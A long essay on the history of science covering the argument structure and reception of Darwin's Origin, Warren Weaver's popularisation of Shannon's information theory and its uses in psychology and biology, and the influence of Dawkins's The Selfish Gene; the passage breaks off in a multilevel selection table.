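Darwin had stronger evidence for common descent than for natural selection, but he put common descent last in *On the Origin of Species*. In 2011 the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that, in terms of the evidence, Darwin wrote the book backwards.

Sober compares how probable an observation O would be if two species had a common ancestor (CA) and if they had been created separately (SC):

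P(O | CA) / P(O | SC)

Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies. That shape helps any fast swimmer, so we might expect it with or without a shared ancestor, and the ratio is about 1. Human and fish embryos both have gill slits, which are of no use to a human. This is much less surprising if humans and fish share an ancestor, so the ratio is far above 1. This argument for common ancestry works even if natural selection has never changed a species, so Darwin could have started with it.

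Ioannidis (2025), in *Reconsidering the Structure of Darwin's 'Long Argument'*, thinks Darwin had a good reason not to. Naturalists could not fully accept common descent while they had no idea how living things could have become so well adapted. Darwin says in his introduction that a naturalist might infer descent from the evidence, but that the conclusion "would be unsatisfactory" until someone showed how species had changed. Readers only had to see that natural selection could have caused these changes, not believe that it had.

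Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence is 20 times more probable if species share ancestors than if they do not. A naturalist who cannot imagine how an eye could evolve might give common descent a chance of 1 in 1,000 before looking at the evidence, and about 2% afterwards. If natural selection makes common descent seem possible, so that the naturalist starts at 1 in 10, the same evidence raises the chance to about 69%. Ioannidis considers such simple calculations incomplete, because the naturalist becomes more confident although nobody has observed anything new.

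This reading fits Darwin's priorities. In 1863 he told the American botanist Asa Gray that he cared a great deal about natural selection, but that it was "utterly unimportant" compared with whether species had been created or modified.

### What naturalists accepted

According to Waggoner, in *History of Evolutionary Thought*, almost all scientists who had studied the question accepted evolution by about 1870, but natural selection took another 50 or 60 years to win wide acceptance.

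Darwin had expected to convince mainly "young and rising naturalists". The philosopher David Hull and his colleagues Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 by looking at when British scientists accepted evolution. Nintil's *age and science* summarises their results. Ten years after the *Origin* appeared, 50 of the 67 scientists in the sample had accepted evolution. They were 39.6 years old on average, compared with 48.1 for those who had not. But age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, and among those who accepted evolution, the younger scientists were no quicker to do so.

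Ten years is too short for a new generation to replace an old one, so most of these scientists must have changed their minds. The study does not show how many did so because of the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same research as evidence that there was no widespread conversion to Darwin's views. Both descriptions can be true if "Darwin's views" includes natural selection, since many scientists accepted descent without it.

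Huxley defended the *Origin* in public, but he would consider natural selection only a hypothesis until someone bred two groups from one stock that were infertile with each other. Darwin tried this with flowers and failed. He also asked the readers of a gardening journal for evidence and expanded his chapter on hybrids, but Huxley remained unconvinced. Gray, another important ally, also thought Darwin had not proved natural selection.

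Other scientists preferred an evolution that God guided towards particular ends. Scientific American points out that unguided selection also needed much more time, which made it more vulnerable to physicists' estimates of the Earth's age. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the cooling of the Earth and Sun that there had not been enough time. Physicists answered him only in the twentieth century, after discovering sources of heat he had not known about.

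### Why *Vestiges* had not done the same

Evolution was already a popular subject in Britain. In 1844 the Scottish publisher Robert Chambers had anonymously published *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, which described a "law of development" leading from a cloud of gas to the solar system, and from simple life to human beings. By the end of 1860 it had sold 23,350 copies in 11 editions.

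*Vestiges* got many people used to the idea of evolution but did not persuade the experts. Lyell, Huxley, the geologist Adam Sedgwick and others attacked it as speculative and scientifically incompetent. Chambers's law gave them no process they could see at work, whereas Darwin could point to pigeon breeding. Pence thinks Darwin chose his opening partly so that natural selection would seem less fanciful than the progress described in *Vestiges*.

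But the books differed in more than arrangement. Darwin was a respected naturalist who had spent eight years classifying barnacles, and he had influential friends. He also knew far more than Chambers and had his own evidence about the distribution of species. Some readers disliked both books, including Sedgwick, who called Darwin's theory "baseless".

Huxley's case is more informative, because he attacked *Vestiges* and then defended the *Origin* without accepting that natural selection was proved. Ioannidis's account would predict this if a plausible cause was enough to make descent believable. Huxley's friendship with Darwin may also have influenced him. The arrangement of the *Origin* probably made it easier for naturalists to take the evidence for descent seriously, but we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the difference was due to it.

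### Jenkin's objection

In June 1867 the Scottish engineer Fleeming Jenkin published an anonymous attack on natural selection. Most scientific critics had disputed Darwin's facts, but Jenkin's review, *The Origin of Species*, accepted them and questioned the reasoning. Morris (1994) reports that Darwin came to consider it the most valuable criticism of his book that he had read. Darwin later told Jenkin that it was also "the most witty", in a letter quoted in Pikaia's *Darwin e Jenkin una storia ancora in corso* (2026).

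Jenkin argued that breeders' experience suggested a limit to how far selection could change a species, and he used Thomson's calculations to argue that there had not been enough time. His most famous objection concerns what happens to a useful new variation that appears in a single individual.

Many people at the time thought that offspring were a blend of their parents. Suppose that an ordinary animal scores 0 for some useful trait and that one animal is born with a score of 1. It has to mate with an ordinary animal, so its offspring score 1/2. If they also mate with ordinary animals, the next generation scores 1/4. After n generations the score is

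1 / 2ⁿ

or less than a thousandth after ten generations. If the advantage is proportional to the score, it halves each time as well, and selection soon has almost nothing to work on.

The argument is weaker than it looks. The Big Questions' *Jenkin Off* (2009) points out that Jenkin's model allows so few surviving offspring that all life would die out within a few generations. In a population of constant size, each animal has an average of two surviving offspring, which it shares with its mate. An animal that scores 1 for the trait then has two offspring that score 1/2 and four grandchildren that score 1/4, so the total stays at 1. Blending spreads the trait thinly through the population without destroying it, and if the trait helps the animals survive, the total rises.

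Blending causes a more serious problem when we consider the whole population. A University of Utah reading guide on the work of the geneticist Ronald Fisher asks students why blending destroys half the variance, a measure of how much individuals differ, in each generation. If V is the variance among parents who mate at random, and each offspring is exactly halfway between its parents, the variance among the offspring is

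(V + V) / 4 = V / 2

Under blending inheritance, less than a thousandth of the original variance is left after ten generations. Selection needs differences between individuals, so it could continue only if a great deal of new variation appeared in every generation.

Darwin took Jenkin's objection seriously and revised his example of a bird that could get its food more easily with a curved beak, as *The Biometric Defense of Darwinism* describes. He now wrote that a curved-beaked race would form if, over many generations, many birds with more or less curved beaks survived and even more birds with the straightest beaks died. Birds with curved beaks would then often mate with each other, so their offspring would keep more of the advantage.

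The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes the fifth edition (1869) as a shift from small individual differences to "strongly marked" variations. The two accounts are compatible if the same marked variation appears in many individuals at once, which Darwin thought could happen when similar animals lived under similar conditions.

This was a reasonable reply to the argument about a single animal, but Darwin still needed a source of new variation. He had proposed one in 1868, in a "provisional hypothesis" that turned out to be wrong. He thought the body's cells shed tiny particles, called gemmules, that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. In his account, the environment could alter the gemmules and so produce new variation.

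Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, published in 1866, offered a better answer, but biologists took little notice until 1900. In Mendel's theory, parents pass on separate units, now called genes, that do not blend. An animal with one copy of a new gene variant passes a complete copy to about half of its offspring. If carriers leave 10% more surviving offspring than other animals, the expected number of copies grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation while the variant is rare, or about 117-fold in 50 generations. Chance can still eliminate a new variant while there are only a few copies, but mating with ordinary animals does not weaken it. Memorial University's *Gregor Mendel 1867* shows that a favoured variant can eventually take over the whole population. Without blending, inheritance by itself also does not halve the variance each generation.

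Mendel's work did not immediately strengthen the case for natural selection. Early geneticists mostly studied variants with large, sudden effects, and Bradley notes that many people therefore thought Mendel's theory contradicted Darwin's gradual evolution. Fisher, Haldane and Wright showed mathematically that the two theories fit together, and Dobzhansky's book later brought their work to naturalists.

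## Weaver's essay on Shannon and the rush to apply information theory

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the mathematics of information theory in the company's technical journal in 1948. According to *Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter of a Shannon biography, only a small group of communications engineers saw its importance at first. The next year Warren Weaver, the Rockefeller Foundation official who had coined the term "molecular biology", explained the theory to a wider audience. He also suggested that it might apply to meaning and persuasion, which Shannon had left out.

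### What Shannon proved

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) described the engineer's problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. A transmitter turns the message into a signal, noise may alter the signal in the channel, and a receiver turns the signal back into a message.

Engineers have to build the system before they know which messages people will send. What matters to them is therefore how many messages are possible and how likely each one is. Shannon's measure of this is entropy:

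H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of message i, and Σ means adding up the terms for all possible messages. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of

−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit

A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, because nobody needs to be told the result.

Shannon proved that no code can send a long series of tosses of the biased coin as 0s and 1s using fewer than 0.47 digits per toss on average. The obvious code uses one digit per toss. But you could take the tosses in pairs and send 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. Two heads come up 81% of the time, so this code averages only 1.29 digits per pair, or about 0.65 per toss. Longer groups get closer to 0.47. Shannon estimated that ordinary English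 is about 50% redundant, so a good code could halve the time needed to telegraph it.

His result about noise was more surprising. If a channel flips one digit in ten at random, sending every digit three times and having the receiver take a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but the message takes three times as long. More repetition reduces errors further but slows transmission even more, so near-perfect accuracy might seem to require a speed near zero.

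Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that at any speed below it, some code makes errors as rare as you like. This channel has a capacity of about 0.53 bits per digit, so roughly 1,900 digits can carry 1,000 digits of message almost perfectly if the code works on very long blocks. Above the capacity, no code can eliminate the errors. Shannon's proof showed that good codes exist, but not how to build practical ones. Engineers did not reach capacity in practice until roughly the 1990s, according to Gallager in *Peter Elias*, a memoir of another early information theorist.

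Shannon's measure of information doesn't depend on what the messages mean. Weaver's example is a choice between two equally likely messages, the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes". The choice represents one bit, because the transmitter can send 0 for the Bible and 1 for "Yes" if the receiver already has both texts.

### Weaver's three levels

Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematics of Communication*, presented the theory to readers of *Scientific American* that July. He then expanded the article into *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), an essay that the University of Illinois Press printed in one volume with Shannon's paper. In it he divided communication into three problems:

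- Level A: how accurately can the symbols be transmitted?
- Level B: how precisely do the symbols convey the intended meaning?
- Level C: how effectively does the meaning influence what the receiver does?

For example, if a doctor phones a patient to say "take two tablets a day", the patient has to hear the words, understand that two is the total for the day, and then take the tablets.

Most of Weaver's essay is a clear and careful account of level A. He warns that information in Shannon's sense "must not be confused with meaning". He adds that saying a single message contains one bit is misleading, because the measure describes the whole set of possible messages. He also warns that noise increases the received signal's entropy by making the signal more varied, which sounds like an improvement to anyone who forgets the special meaning of "information".

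In the last part, Weaver moves on to levels B and C. He argues soundly that the limits at level A also restrict the other two, because people cannot understand or act on words that never reach them. But he also calls the theory of level A "at least to a significant degree, also a theory of levels B and C". In the magazine article, he had claimed only that the theory was "helpful and suggestive" at those levels.

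No theorem of Shannon's supports the stronger claim. Weaver's more specific suggestions have the same problem, although he hedged nearly all of them.

| Weaver's suggestion | How he hedged it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An audience has a capacity, and exceeding it causes general confusion | "Probably true, by direct analogy" | A measure of how much meaning an audience can take in |
| A speaker could adjust a message to allow for "semantic noise", or unintended distortions of meaning | One can "imagine" it as another box in the diagram | A way to add and subtract meanings |
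| Information and meaning may trade off against each other, like certain pairs of quantities in quantum theory | A "vague feeling" | Any quantity that stands for meaning |
| The probabilities of word sequences may help explain how context affects meaning | "Particularly promising" | A link between how likely a word is and what it means |

When Weaver introduced the idea of an audience's capacity, he added in brackets that "even the words are right!" He was encouraged that "capacity" suited both channels and audiences, but sharing a word doesn't show that they obey the same law. Near the end, he wrote that the analysis had clarified matters so well that people were perhaps ready, for the first time, for "a real theory of meaning". His firmest warnings come many pages earlier, and readers could easily forget them while remembering this promise.

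John Pierce, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Laboratories, later reviewed this period in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973). He thought that Weaver understood Shannon's work well but, like many others after him, was not satisfied with the scope Shannon had claimed for it. Pierce added that linguists had rejected the statistical models of language that attracted Weaver. Weaver's interest in those models now looks more justified than the linguists' rejection of them, since large language models produce text by predicting what is likely to come next.

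### Six tones

Some psychologists learned the mathematics as well as the vocabulary. In the early 1950s, a group of psychologists and engineers at MIT ran a well-attended weekly seminar on information theory. Duncan Luce, who became a leading mathematical psychologist, learned the subject there.

The best-known paper from this work is *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). George Miller, a psychologist at Harvard, treated a person as a communication channel, with what they hear or see as the input and their answer as the output. In his main example, the psychologist Irwin Pollack played tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second. Listeners had to identify each tone by its number, and Pollack then told them the right answer. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three different ones, and rarely did when there were four. They often made mistakes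 with five or more, and made many with 14.

The amount of information a listener transmits is the entropy of the tones minus the uncertainty about the tone that remains once we know the listener's answer. Eight equally likely tones have an entropy of 3 bits. If each answer narrows the tone down to two equally likely candidates, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the listener has transmitted 2 bits. As Pollack went from two tones to 14, the input rose from 1 bit to 3.8, but the transmitted information levelled off at about 2.5 bits. That is equivalent to sorting the tones, however many there are, into about six classes without error.

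Spreading the tones over a wider range hardly helped. Listeners who could tell apart five high tones, and separately five low ones, could not manage all ten together. Because bits do not depend on the units of the original measurement, Miller could compare pitch with quite different senses:

| What people judged | Information transmitted |
|---|---|
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 bits |
| Loudness | 2.3 bits |
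| Pitch | 2.5 bits |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 bits |
| Pitch and loudness together | 3.1 bits |

Judgments of a single quality averaged 2.6 bits. Judging pitch and loudness together gave more than either alone, but well short of the 4.8 bits expected if people could judge the two independently. Miller admitted he could not explain people with absolute pitch, who can identify 50 or 60 tones.

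Here psychologists calculated a quantity that Shannon had defined, and it revealed a similarity between the senses that would otherwise have been hard to see. They did not use his theorem about noise. Shannon's capacity is what a channel can achieve with the best possible code, which requires long strings of signals. Pollack's listeners judged one tone at a time and could not use such a code, so what Miller called "channel capacity" is a measured limit on performance.

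In 2003 Luce gave a more basic reason why the programme had faded. Shannon's theory treats messages as interchangeable labels, so its entropy formula ignores the order of tones and the distances between them. Suppose one listener hears eight tones and confuses the lowest with the second lowest, the third with the fourth, and so on up the scale, while another confuses the lowest with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. Both transmit 2 bits, although a psychologist would want very different explanations for them. Real listeners' answers also depend on the previous tone, strongly when the two tones are close and almost not at all when they are far apart.

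Early on, psychologists also hoped that reaction times would rise linearly with the entropy of the signals people might have to respond to. Exceptions soon appeared, and Donald Laming, who had developed the idea further than anyone in a 1968 book, eventually called it hopeless. *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, a critique of these applications, points out that psychologists wanted a measure that adds up over independent events, and that any such function of probability must be a logarithm. A logarithm in the analysis is therefore not evidence that the brain works like a telephone line.

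By the end of the century, most psychologists used little of the theory except the word "bit". They still spoke of "information processing", but usually without calculating entropies. The decline may not be permanent. Nelson's *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* introduces recent models of decision making that use the theory again. A 2024 talk at the University of California, Irvine, *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?*, returned to Luce's argument.

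### Bits and codes in biology

Biologists had less success with the numbers. Henry Quastler, a radiologist at the University of Illinois, organised a symposium on information theory in biology in 1952. For the published volume, he and the physicist Sidney Dancoff estimated that specifying every atom in a human body would take on the order of 10²⁸ bits. But human DNA has about three billion positions with four possible units at each, or 2 bits per position. That gives at most about six billion bits, more than a billion billion times fewer. Neither figure is wrong, because entropy depends on which alternatives are counted. The two calculations counted different ones, and nothing in biology determined which to use.

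Estimates for the sense organs had a similar weakness. Homer Jacobson put the capacity of the ear at about 50,000 bits per second and the eye at 4.3 million. Pierce found these rates unreasonably high and doubted that they measured a rate in Shannon's sense. Unlike a telephone engineer, who can choose the code and study the messages, researchers could not choose the ear's code and did not know in detail what it was sending or what the brain needed from it.

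The looser language of codes and messages proved much more useful. Some of it came from Schrödinger, who had already written of a "code-script" in 1944. Calling DNA a code led people to ask how four kinds of unit could specify the 20 kinds of building block in proteins. Pairs of units allow only 16 combinations, which is too few, while groups of three allow 64. People could work this out by counting, without Shannon's theorems, but counting couldn't show which group stands for which building block. Biochemists found that out by experiment, beginning in 1961, when Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave cell extracts an artificial RNA made of one repeated unit and got a protein chain made of one repeated building block.

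Biologists drew a good question from the vocabulary of information theory and answered it with their own methods. Psychologists adopted the theory's method, which worked well for one kind of experiment but then caused problems when applied elsewhere.

### Shannon, Wiener and Elias object

In a December 1955 editorial, L. A. De Rosa, who chaired the engineers' professional group, asked whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics, or keep to communication by radio and wire. Monoskop's annotated bibliography, *Information theory*, quotes the editorial.

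Shannon answered in 1956 with a one-page editorial called "The Bandwagon". In a passage that Noll quotes in *Claude E. Shannon*, he wrote that the theory "has certainly been sold, if not oversold". He said that applying it to other fields required a "slow tedious process of hypothesis and verification", not just the translation of words into a new domain. He added that if people sometimes behave like ideal decoders, that is an experimental fact, which researchers have to test in many situations.

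A few months later in the same journal, Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, took nearly the opposite view to Shannon's about how broad the field should be. He wanted information theory to return to "the general statistical concept of communication", which for him included much of science. Yet like Shannon, he complained that people had turned the measure of information into "the single dominant idea of all".

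Peter Elias, an information theorist at MIT, mocked the results. In *Two Famous Papers*, Elias (1958) described an article that different people kept writing under different titles, and called it "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion". Its author is an engineer or physicist who notices that psychology, genetics or business organisation can be described in terms of noise, codes and entropy. He believes he has put psychology on a scientific basis for the first time and leaves the psychologists to fill in the details, having avoided learning what they already know or are trying to find out.

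Elias suggested that such an author "give up larceny for a life of honest toil" by finding a competent psychologist so the two could spend several years learning from each other. He also wanted people to stop writing long, highly technical solutions to problems that didn't matter. Gallager, his former student, says the editorial gave reviewers the courage to reject worthless papers. He denies that Elias opposed speculation, and points out that Elias had helped found a journal with a broader scope and had worked with Noam Chomsky on syntax.

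### How much was Weaver's doing

Others had taken these ideas beyond engineering before Weaver did. Wiener's *Cybernetics*, whose subtitle refers to communication "in the Animal and the Machine", came out in 1948, the year before Weaver's essay. Wiener also wrote about cybernetics in *Scientific American* eight months before Weaver's article appeared there, and published a popular book on it in 1950. Scientists from many fields had been meeting at conferences on cybernetics since 1946. Pierce considered almost all of *Cybernetics* irrelevant to Shannon's theory, but someone who wanted to write about entropy and the brain could easily have started with Wiener's book.

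The armed forces paid for some of the research. The US Navy supported Miller's paper, and an Air Force laboratory gave him unpublished measurements. The military had good reason to care how many signals an operator could tell apart.

Shannon's own writing also encouraged the rush. He showed that words chosen at random, with the right probabilities, start to look like English, and he connected redundancy with crossword puzzles. Pierce thought that these examples, together with "the compelling phrase information theory", had drawn people into writing about information theory and art. The technical paper alone could also attract researchers. Elias found Shannon's work while looking for a doctoral topic at Harvard and, in Gallager's words, "was hooked for life".

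Weaver gave Shannon's theory a form that people outside engineering could read, and his essay stayed in print with Shannon's paper for decades. But Pierce says the joint book got few reviews, probably because Shannon's part had already appeared. Weaver also had influence in other ways. During the war he had commissioned the secret report on prediction in which Wiener treated communication as a statistical problem. In 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation, where Weaver was still a director, sponsored a cybernetics congress in Paris that drew 300 people.

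Events in the Soviet Union suggest that the theory would have spread beyond engineering without Weaver's essay. According to Monoskop, the editor of the 1953 Russian translation of Shannon's paper removed the words "information" and "communication", put "entropy" in quotation marks, and told readers that it had nothing to do with entropy in physics. Two years later, three Soviet specialists in military computing published an article that presented cybernetics as a general "doctrine of information". They used "information" to cover everything from the signals in a control device to the environment's effects on living things and the knowledge people gain by learning. They may have read Weaver in English, but Wiener had already given them the name "cybernetics" and most of the programme.

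## The Selfish Gene and a new way to see known results

Weaver encouraged people to use Shannon's theory in ways nobody had yet worked out. By contrast, when Richard Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, wrote *The Selfish Gene* (1976), other biologists had already worked out most of the science in it. Their results were scattered across separate works on insects, birds, fights and families, and Dawkins described them all from the gene's point of view.

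### What biologists already had

In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists often explained animal behaviour by its benefit to the species. For example, they thought stags settled disputes by locking antlers because deadlier fights would harm the species. In *The strategic revolution*, the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2016) describes how Vero Wynne-Edwards made this reasoning explicit in 1962, when he argued that birds hold back from breeding so that the population does not run out of food.

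George Williams attacked such explanations in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), mainly because groups of cooperators are vulnerable to cheats. Jamie Weir, writing in *The Freethinker* in June 2026, gives the example of meerkats, which take turns watching for predators. A meerkat that never takes its turn still hears the others' alarm calls but runs less risk. If it leaves more offspring and they inherit the habit, cheats spread until nobody keeps watch.

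Williams argued that biologists should not appeal to selection between groups when an advantage to individuals would explain the same facts, though he did not prove that group selection never matters. David Lack had already found an individual advantage that explains why birds limit the number of eggs they lay. Birds that lay too many raise fewer chicks, and the best number is lower when food is scarce.

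Individual advantage cannot explain a bee that dies defending its hive. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene variant for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives, who may carry copies of it. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness. In simple cases, r is the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of a particular gene from the same recent ancestor.

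- For full siblings, r is 1/2. Your copy came from one of your parents, who had a one in two chance of passing it to your sibling as well.
- For first cousins, r is 1/8. There is a 1/2 chance that your copy came from the parent on the cousin's side of the family, a 1/2 chance that this parent's sibling also has it, and a 1/2 chance that the sibling passed it to your cousin.

Suppose an alarm call reduces the caller's offspring by 0.1 on average and increases each listener's by 0.3. If one sibling is listening, the benefit weighted by relatedness (rb) is 0.15, which exceeds the caller's loss, so calling spreads. One cousin adds only about 0.04, but three add about 0.11, which is just enough. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the break-even number in each case.

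Robert Trivers extended this reasoning to families in 1974. A mother is equally related to all her chicks, so she does best by moving food from one to another whenever the second gains more than the first loses. But a chick is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so it does best by giving up food only when the sibling gains more than twice what the chick loses. Mother and chick are therefore in conflict when the sibling's gain is between one and two times the chick's loss. Trivers had also shown in 1971 how unrelated animals could benefit from exchanging favours. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory, the mathematics of strategies whose success depends on what others do, to explain why animals often limit their fights.

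### One point of view for all the cases

Dawkins asked in each of these cases which gene variant leaves more copies of itself. Williams had given the main reason for asking this. He pointed out that Socrates may have had many children, but his body and his combination of genes died with him. Sexual reproduction breaks up such combinations in every generation, and only the genes can last long enough for selection to change how common they are.

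This argument depends on an unusual definition of a gene. Williams and Dawkins defined a gene as any stretch of chromosome that passes intact through enough generations for selection to act on it. Ågren (2023) points out in *Genes and organisms in the legacy of the modern synthesis* that a gene in this sense can be arbitrarily long, and that the whole genome of a mitochondrion (a structure that supplies a cell with energy) counts as one.

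Dawkins called anything that makes copies of itself a replicator. Good replicators last a long time, make many copies and make them accurately. He called bodies "survival machines", and later "vehicles", because they carry the replicators and deal with the outside world. A "selfish" gene variant can therefore spread by making a good body, or by making an animal act unselfishly towards others that carry copies of that variant.

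Hamilton had written in 1963 that whether a gene for altruism spreads depends on whether the behaviour benefits the gene rather than the animal. In 1972 he briefly imagined an intelligent gene choosing between behaviours. But he and the others usually wrote about the advantage to individuals, and Gardner notes that Dawkins told his readers this.

Dawkins used almost no equations, although he was willing to do arithmetic. In his version of an example from Maynard Smith, a "hawk" fights until it wins or suffers a serious injury. A "dove" only threatens, and runs away if its opponent attacks. Winning is worth 50 points, an injury costs 100, and a long bout of threats costs each dove 10. The average scores are:

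| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −25 | 50 |
| Dove | 0 | 15 |

A lone hawk among doves gets 50 points per contest while the doves get 15 from each other, so hawks spread. A lone dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks average −25, so doves spread. The population settles at seven hawks for every five doves, when both average 6.25. They would all do better if all were doves, but hawks would spread through such a population. A reader who follows this example understands why the good of the species is a poor guide to how animals behave.

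### A change of view without a new prediction

Dawkins wrote *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) mainly for biologists. In the opening, he calls the book "unabashed advocacy" and does not offer a testable hypothesis, and Science 2.0's *Extended phenotype how Richard Dawkins got it wrong twice* concludes from this that the book is not science. Dawkins compared his argument to the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, both of which fit the lines equally well. Similarly, a biologist can see an animal maximising its inclusive fitness (its own reproduction plus its effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness, r) or see genes spreading through the animals they build.

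In the preface to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins decided that this comparison had been too cautious. It implied that the two views were equally good, whereas a new way of seeing old facts can lead scientists to theories they would not otherwise have thought of.

Gardner rightly objects that neither view can be more correct if both always give the same predictions. But one can still be easier to use, as Feynman's diagrams were easier than Schwinger's equivalent method. Maynard Smith called inclusive fitness "an absolute swine to calculate" and preferred to count genes. Most biologists who study behaviour have nevertheless kept inclusive fitness, so the advantage of counting genes was less clear than that of the diagrams.

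Genes that spread at the expense of the body they are in are the better case for Dawkins's change of view. A parent normally passes a given gene copy to half its offspring, so an animal with 10 offspring passes it to 5 on average. Suppose a variant reduces the number of offspring to 8 but destroys sperm or eggs that lack it, so that 90% of the offspring inherit it. The animal then passes on 7.2 copies on average, so the variant spreads although it harms its carriers, and asking how it helps the animal can't explain why.

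Biologists knew of such genes before 1976, and Gardner's "big disappointment" with *The Selfish Gene* is that Dawkins hardly used them. Gardner thinks Dawkins's way of seeing genes even hid some conflicts from him, because Dawkins thought of a gene as all the copies of a variant in the population, and those copies do not share a single parent of origin. A male bee, for example, has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. The genes a female got from her father are certain to be in her full sisters, while each gene from her mother has only a one in two chance of being in a given full sister. If a gene could act differently depending on which parent it came from, the father's copy would gain more from helping sisters than the mother's copy. David Haig later built a theory on conflicts of this kind to explain why some genes are active only when they come from one particular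 parent.

Dawkins suggested in 1976 that much of the DNA with no obvious use might be a parasite. In 1980 *Nature* published two papers that developed this idea of "selfish DNA". Leslie Orgel wrote one with Francis Crick, whom Schrödinger's book had influenced decades earlier, and they cited Dawkins. *Selfish genetic elements*, a 2018 review that Ågren co-wrote, says research on such DNA benefited greatly from the gene's-eye view. Ågren is not a neutral judge, because he uses that view in his own work. But the two 1980 papers show that the gene's-eye view soon led to new science.

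### Evidence of an effect on biologists

Gardner says that he became an evolutionary biologist because of *The Selfish Gene*, and that it still brings students into the field. The geneticist Jerry Coyne wrote in 2026 that its point of view had influenced him and many colleagues. These statements, like Yanai and Lercher's, came at least 40 years after the book. They are good evidence that biologists admire it, but the biologists may remember their reasons for choosing a career as simpler than they were.

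As early as 1980, Sewall Wright, whose landscape Dobzhansky had borrowed, called the gene's-eye view a "false statement, backed by great prestige". The view clearly had influential supporters by then, though Dawkins may not have been the one who won them over. Ågren thinks Williams's book may have had more influence on professional biologists.

The view also entered teaching. In the 1993 edition of their widely used textbook on animal behaviour, John Krebs and Nicholas Davies wrote that field biologists tend to think about individuals while theorists think "in terms of selfish genes". Krebs worked in the same Oxford department as Dawkins, so he did not need the book to learn the idea.

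Dawkins himself collected evidence against giving his book too much credit. In the notes to the 1989 edition, he counted how often scientists had cited Hamilton's 1964 papers each year. Citations began to rise in about 1974, before both *The Selfish Gene* and Edward O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* (1975), which also promoted Hamilton's work. Dawkins concluded that the two books might have been symptoms of the growing interest rather than its cause. *The Selfish Gene* could still have helped sustain that interest and spread it to people who did not read the original papers.

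### The word "selfish"

In 1979 the philosopher Mary Midgley attacked the book in an article that Rodríguez Palenzuela thinks is largely forgotten (*Mary Midgley contra el gen egoísta*, 2026). Midgley wrote that genes cannot be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous". Dawkins replied that he had defined selfishness by its effects, not by motives. In his sense, a behaviour is selfish if it improves an individual's chances at another's expense. He had also warned readers not to think of genes as conscious, and said he could always translate the metaphor back into respectable terms.

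This answers Midgley's simplest objection, but not her worry that the ordinary meaning of "selfish" would return. Dawkins had written in his first chapter that we should teach generosity because "we are born selfish". His argument about genes does not imply that we are, since a gene may spread by making people generous to their families. In the thirtieth-anniversary edition he conceded that the phrase was misleading and asked readers to ignore it. He also thought *The Immortal Gene*, a publisher's suggestion, might have been a better title.

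### Genes as bookkeeping

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, argued that selection acts on bodies, because bodies live or die. In his view, gene frequencies change as a result, so counting genes is only bookkeeping. His colleague Richard Lewontin and the philosopher Elliott Sober used the gene variant that causes sickle-cell disease to make a similar argument in 1982. People with two copies become seriously ill, while people with one copy are mostly well and have some protection against malaria.

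Suppose that where malaria is common, people with no copies have a relative success of 0.9, those with one copy 1, and those with two copies 0.2. These numbers are invented. If a fraction q of all the copies of this gene in the population are the sickle variant, the average success of each variant is

- sickle: 1 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 1 − 0.8q
- ordinary: 0.9 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 0.9 + 0.1q

The two are equal when q is 1/9, or about 11%. The sickle variant spreads below that frequency and declines above it. Counting genes gives the right answer, but only after someone has worked out what happens to each kind of body. Sober and Lewontin concluded that the cause lies in the bodies and the averages only reflect its effects.

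Defenders of the gene's-eye view reply that the second copy is part of a gene's environment, like the climate. Ågren traces this idea to Ronald Fisher, who in 1918 treated everything except the gene in question as its surroundings. Both sides predict 11%, so measuring sickle-cell frequencies could not settle the dispute. Gould and Lewontin have a good case here, but their objection is much weaker for a gene that destroys rival sperm, because its variants differ in success even within one body.

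In *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, Sterelny points out that the two men agreed on more than their quarrels suggested. For example, both thought that complex adaptations usually develop through many small changes. Dawkins also had critics outside Gould's side, such as Ernst Mayr, who praised him for popularising Darwinism but called his theory of the gene "totally non-Darwinian".

### The return of groups

Dawkins used the gene's-eye view to argue against group selection, but the two are compatible. Even if genes are the only things that last, they can still spread partly because some groups do better than others. In *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins accepted that the dispute over groups was about vehicles, not replicators. Tanghe (2025), in *The Selfish Gene at 50*, calls the original book both a milestone and a "millstone", partly because he thinks its argument against group selection was misguided.

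Biologists who study multilevel selection look at competition within and between groups together. For example, two groups of 100 animals might contain 80 and 20 altruists. Each animal has one offspring plus twice the fraction of altruists in its group, but altruists have 0.5 fewer.

| | Offspring of altruists | Offspring of others | Altruists before | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
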